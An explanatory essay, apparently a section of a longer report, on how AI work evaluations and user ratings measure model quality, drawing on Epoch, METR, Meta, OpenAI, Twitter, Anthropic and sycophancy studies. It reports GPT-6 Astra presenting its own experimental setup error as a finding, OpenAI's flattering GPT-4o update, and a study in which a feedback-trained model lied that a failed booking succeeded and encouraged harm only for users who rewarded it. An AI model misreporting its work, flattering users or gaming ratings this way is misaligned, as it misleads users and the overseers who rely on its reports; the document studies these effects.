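In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, were also close, at 166 and 169.

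*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the next round, in November, which tested those two models and four others. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the index. None of the six models met the standard for employees.

A 17-point difference is less certain than it looks when it comes from a few tasks. If the difference between two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference over the October round's 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, and a gap of 17 would be only just distinguishable from chance. The criteria also reflect what one organization wants, and another employer might rank the two models differently.

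*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every October submission if an employee had produced it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch could use 65% of the work. Models may also have met mostly the easier criteria.

Some faults were factual. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Other faults were more a matter of taste. For example, Fable 5.1 made a chart with too much information to be clear, whereas an Epoch designer had made a simple one.

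These examples suggest that people still contribute by noticing problems that their written criteria don't specify. A criterion such as "interprets the results correctly" is easy to write, but whoever applies it has to notice that the missing answers came from a bad setting. Epoch could now have a program check that every run has enough room to finish, but the next experiment may fail in a way that nobody has listed. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about letting them apply the broad criteria.

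People can sometimes stop checking a task. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Because the evaluation drops tasks that models have mastered, its average score understates their progress.

### When people misjudge what a clock can measure

Experts can also be wrong about their own work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had sped them up, but the recorded times showed that the tools had slowed them down. Random errors would have tended to cancel out, but these developers overestimated their speed on average. Recorded time is therefore the better measure of how long a task took, and where the developers' opinions differ from it, the difference is mostly a shared mistake.

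The developers may still have been reporting something real, such as work that felt easier. A researcher who wants to measure effort should ask about it separately instead of inferring it from a wrong estimate of time. The tools in the trial are now old, so the slowdown itself is poor evidence about current tools.

The slowdown surprised METR, partly because the best models of early 2025 could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. METR thinks the maintainers' reviews make the slowdown slightly less surprising. A developer who receives code that passes its tests but isn't fit to merge still has to spend time finding and fixing the faults, and the benchmark doesn't measure that time.

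The trial also gives a reason to distrust time estimates in expert reviews. METR's maintainers estimated how long they would need to write each change themselves, and METR's staff had earlier estimated how long the stdlib-js submission would take to repair, but nobody timed that work. METR suggests a study that would measure how long agents and people take to produce a finished change, including the rounds of review. A maintainer would still have to decide when the change was finished.

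## User clicks and ratings in live products

A company whose AI product has millions of users can learn from them without recruiting anyone. It can record when they click links, accept suggested lines of code, come back the next day or press a thumbs-up button. These records come from people, but they cost about as little to collect as test results.

Clicks and return visits count as automated signals. A thumbs-up is closer to a judgment, but users aren't asked a definite question when they give one. They may press the button because an answer was correct or because it was kind, and they may press it before trying the advice. METR's maintainers, by contrast, were asked whether they would merge the change, and they had the project's code to check it against and time to read it.

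An accepted suggestion can mislead in the same way. A programmer may accept a line of code and delete it ten minutes later, and the log will show a success unless someone also records the deletion.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

These signals are useful because they are plentiful and come from people with real problems to solve. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. Users also know what they wanted. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models revised replies with or without the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the user's problem more often, but in most settings an automated judge preferred the ones made without it.

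Han and colleagues at Meta studied the company's chatbot, which let users add a heart to a reply. About 0.1% of replies received one. New users who gave hearts more often on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of replies given a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying, which would raise a 50% chance to about 52%. This correlation may not be causal, because people who already like the product may both give hearts and return.

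The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live trials. As with benchmark rankings, averages are much easier to predict than single reactions. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this reward had, and tried each on at least a million user prompts:

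| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is a rise from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. It shows little about what people thought of the 99,872 replies that received no heart. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so a drop in that score doesn't establish whether users were worse off. If annotators have different priorities from users, that difference may explain some of the drop.

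The word "bye" became more common because users often give a heart to close a conversation. In one example, a version trained on hearts answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. But replies with "bye" were only about twice as likely as others to get a heart, so the extra farewells would explain a gain of roughly 2%. Han and colleagues think most of the gain came from a more cheerful tone. Their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it penalized justified refusals, which Arena voters also disliked.

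### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not report retraining the model without the new reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase in flattery came from the ratings.

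Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings is likely to do well in a trial that counts them, so the trial was not an independent check on the new reward.

Experienced staff also talk with each new model before its release. Some said this one "felt" slightly off in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company launched the model because users in the trial had responded well.

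By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the fuller account, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over personality or honesty problems even when live trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and let volunteers try some models early.

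The testers had noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings, but "slightly off" was too vague for a programmer to know what to measure. As with FrontierCode's criteria, people had to identify the fault before OpenAI could write a test for it.

OpenAI's accounts can't show how often testers' unease is right, because they cover only one update, which people had reason to examine because it went wrong. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 10 updates, 2 of which would turn out badly if released. A company that blocked all 10 would avoid the 2 bad releases but be wrong about the other 8. As with rejected code, nobody learns how a withheld update would have done. To measure the value of testers' impressions, a company could record them before every release and later compare them with complaints, surveys and rollbacks.

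### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies have relied on behavioral signals for much longer. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted.

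They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them. The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations:

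| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants more tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.06 would mean that a random tweet from the engagement ranking would score higher than a random recent one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred that ranking for all tweets, including political ones.

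Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated wishes. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated wishes therefore still reflected people's political loyalties, which they may well endorse on reflection.

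The researchers could reduce the hostility by favoring less hostile tweets whenever a reader's answers were tied, but they based that rule on their own view of a good feed rather than on the readers' answers. The study is also a limited test of stated preference because the pool had only twenty tweets, about half of them came from the engagement ranking, and answering a quick yes, no or "indifferent" to each tweet takes little reflection.

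### When a few users reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn from ratings if some users reward bad behavior. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

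In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip and its booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another task, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second task respond this way. The assistant learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Average ratings can hide such a pattern. If approval among the 2% rises from 40% to 90% and nobody else's changes, overall approval rises by one point, and the developer sees a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

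Safeguards helped only partly. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of booking. Paid annotators would be harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves.

The researchers designed the experiment's simulated users to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows how training on such ratings can affect a model, but not how many real people give them. Williams and colleagues argue that the number hardly matters if 2% of users are enough to produce the effect.

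### Ratings of real assistants

Anthropic has looked for similar ratings among real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for conversations with Claude that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 of the 1.5 million conversations examined from December 2025.

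The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. They did so much less often than average when they seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgments or followed its scripts. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more favorable ratings than average.

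The drop in ratings after people acted is partly a result of the method, because the classifier often recognized these cases by the user's regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The figures therefore don't show how often people regret following Claude's advice. Anthropic also cautions that people who leave ratings may differ from other users, and that they tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. No one knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. In that case, the ratings would be evidence of what users value as much as evidence of a mistake.

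They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. The replies it picked were potentially disempowering about as often as randomly chosen ones, so this reward model neither amplified nor corrected the tendency in users' ratings.

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from differences between users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher and trusted the model more. In a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 adults to use no AI or to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one over three weeks.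 Those with the sycophantic AI consistently found their conversations more helpful than those with the other AIs did. But they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

The difference was small, the researchers had labeled the measure exploratory, and they had picked topics where agreement could do harm. They found no effect on how much time participants spent with other people. Still, a developer who asked for a rating after each of the 12 sessions would have seen only the benefit. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

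People don't always give flattering replies higher ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings of replies about conflicts at work and at home rose as the replies became less critical, then fell once they became openly sycophantic. Participants judged prepared replies to invented situations, and flattery may be easier to notice when it is aimed at someone else.

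*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports that extra flattery did not raise ratings, even in live conversations. The study tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, each with different instructions. About 400 people either discussed policy with one version or got its feedback on emails they had written. They rated the version told to put accuracy first lower for respect and satisfaction than the other three. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the model without special instructions, but with about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed modest differences.

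On a benchmark separate from the participants' conversations, the accurate version kept to the truth under pressure 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. The policy questions participants discussed had no right answers, and an automated judge rated the final emails about equally good in every group. Participants may therefore have disliked the accurate version's manner without ever benefiting from its accuracy, so the result is weak evidence that people would choose a pleasant falsehood over a correction they needed.

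### What later or better questions could fix

Many of these problems come from asking users for ratings too early. A traveler who rates the booking assistant at the airport will know whether it gave false information. Ratings given after a purchase had a similar benefit in the shopping experiment. A company could also check whether accepted code is still in use a month later.

Surveys could fix other problems by asking a random sample of users a specific question, such as whether the advice worked. The company would then no longer depend on the one reply in a thousand that someone chose to mark with a heart. But some people will ignore the survey, and those who have given up on the product may be the least likely to answer.

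Detecting harm that users don't connect with the assistant requires comparing groups. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of an AI, so they could link it to less satisfying social lives without participants having to blame it. Detecting an effect of that size, 0.2 standard deviations, takes about 400 people per group, which is easy for a company with millions of users. Such outcomes are better suited to deciding whether to release a model than to training it. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a model's replies than hearts are.

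Asking for ratings later doesn't help when the user never discovers the mistake. The people in Anthropic's data who had adopted false beliefs might give the same high rating a year later, and only someone who checked the facts could correct that rating. Users' ratings also leave out other people the AI affects. Someone who receives a hostile message drafted by an AI can't rate it, however satisfied the sender may be.

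Someone also has to decide which later outcome counts as good. By the end of the three weeks, participants with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. A company would record that as a success if it measured return visits, but as a loss if it measured satisfaction with friends. More data on either wouldn't determine which one the company should aim for.
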